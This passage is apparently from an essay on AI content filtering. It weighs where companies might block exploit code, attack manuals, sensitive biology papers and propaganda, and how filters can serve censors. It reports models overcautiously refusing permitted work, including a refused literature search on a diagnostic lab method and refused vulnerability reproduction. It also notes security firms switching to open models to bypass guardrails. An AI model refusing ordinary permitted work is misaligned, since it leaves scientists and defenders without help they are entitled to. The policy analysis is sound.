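The next table sets the six kinds of public material against the points where a company can act. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Material | Request or query | Page | Request and page together | Answer | User's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability records | Leave open | Leave open | Leave open | Leave open | Watch for attacks on other people's systems |
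| Exploit code | Stop requests to attack a victim | Block only sites that spread malware | Worth testing | Limit new exploits to vetted users | Vet security staff |
| Weapons and attack information | Stop requests for attack plans | Block manuals written for attackers | Worth using | Stop plans and working instructions | Watch for repeated refusals |
| Sensitive biology papers | Stop requests about weapons | Leave open | Too uncertain | Withhold the most dangerous details | Vet scientists; watch long projects |
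| Propaganda | Stop requests for covert campaigns | Label the source | Unnecessary | Name the publisher and correct false claims | Watch for networks of fake accounts |
| Research on persuasion | Leave open | Leave open | Leave open | Leave open | Watch for covert campaigns |

Blocking a page is most defensible when the page itself contains the harmful instructions and few people have a good reason to read it. Manuals written for attackers meet both conditions, and historians and counter-terrorism staff who need them could apply for access. A list of known manuals would probably work better than a classifier, given how many pages of instructions Llama Guard missed.

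Vulnerability records and biology papers both fail the test, because every administrator needs the records and most of the papers' readers are the scientists they were written for. For biology, a company has more reason to restrict the model's answer, where it can give a general explanation and leave out the details an attacker would need most.

A filter needs to distinguish usable instructions for a harmful procedure from text that only mentions it. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that some models blocked requests that only referred to a harmful procedure, even when told to flag only text that supplied usable steps. A developer who writes a narrower rule therefore also has to check that the filter follows it.

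Monitoring an account over time can reveal what no single page or question would. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. A page filter would probably have helped little, because scientists read sensitive papers every day. But monitoring requires the company to keep and examine private conversations, including those of people who have done nothing wrong.

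### When filters stop the wrong people

Scientists and security staff already complain about false alarms. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im blog, 2026) describes a request to research a laboratory method used in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and a molecular biologist graded the best open model above Opus 5. This was one request, graded by one judge, but it was an ordinary literature search, the kind browsing is supposed to make easier.

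When a model refuses to help with security work, a flaw can go unrepaired. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, quotes Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, as saying that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. A suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice, and researchers also need a working attack to check that the repair holds.

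People in the industry told InternetUA that the models remain inconsistent even for users with vetted access, which is meant to solve this problem. The same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. In *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that such restrictions slow teams responding to a live attack, while the attackers work without them. Neither source gives figures for the delay.

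According to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), refusals are pushing security companies to use several models and run open-weight ones themselves. One executive told InternetUA that the policy drives law-abiding specialists to Chinese open models. If defenders can switch to open models this easily, attackers can too.

### Tools for censors

A more general objection is that any filter good enough to keep a model away from dangerous pages could also keep it away from politically inconvenient ones. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended, is "unintentionally building a censor's toolkit". They compare filtering the training data, training the model further, and controlling it while it runs. Controls on a running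 model, such as classifiers on requests and answers, are the easiest to misuse because they need little computing or expertise and an operator can change them immediately.

Ball and Hackemann draw their evidence from products already in use. Journalists at the *Financial Times* watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because the answer had triggered a filter. Chinese regulators reportedly require developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann also describe how Elon Musk's company altered Grok to reflect his politics, apparently by changing its standing instructions.

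Filters can suppress harmless material without anyone intending it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which blocklists removed non-pornographic writing by queer people and sex educators. The paper also compared four filters for training data with three classifiers for finished products and found that they often disagreed about what was unsafe. One of the classifiers, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, has a category for "politically sensitive topics", which accounted for 23% of its unsafe verdicts on sentences that none of the four filters had flagged.

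The objection is especially strong for browsing, because a model that silently skips a page can still produce an answer that looks complete, whereas someone whose browser blocks a site can usually see that something is missing. A filter that classifies pages by their meaning is also more useful to a censor than a list of sites, because it can find an account of a forbidden event on any site.

The best reply is that giving up safety filters would not stop censors. Governments can already ban foreign models, and keyword blocking is far older than language models. But people would lose protection against the rare user who wants to kill someone. Ball and Hackemann themselves do not want alignment research to stop, because unprotected models would be easier for criminals and terrorists to use.

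Under one proposed test, a filter is misuse rather than protection if it violates recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge it. A filter on bomb-making instructions can pass this test if the company publishes its categories, tells users when it has withheld a page, hears appeals and lets an independent auditor look for political blocking. A secret filter on lawful biology papers would be much harder to defend. The test therefore justifies narrow filters that people can inspect, but companies do not currently run their filters this way.

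Ball and Hackemann also want many competing models, so that no company or government decides what everyone can read. That protects well against censorship, but it weakens safety filters for the same reason, since a user refused by one model can try another. A government could close that gap only by imposing the same filter on every model, which would give it the control over information that Ball and Hackemann warn about.
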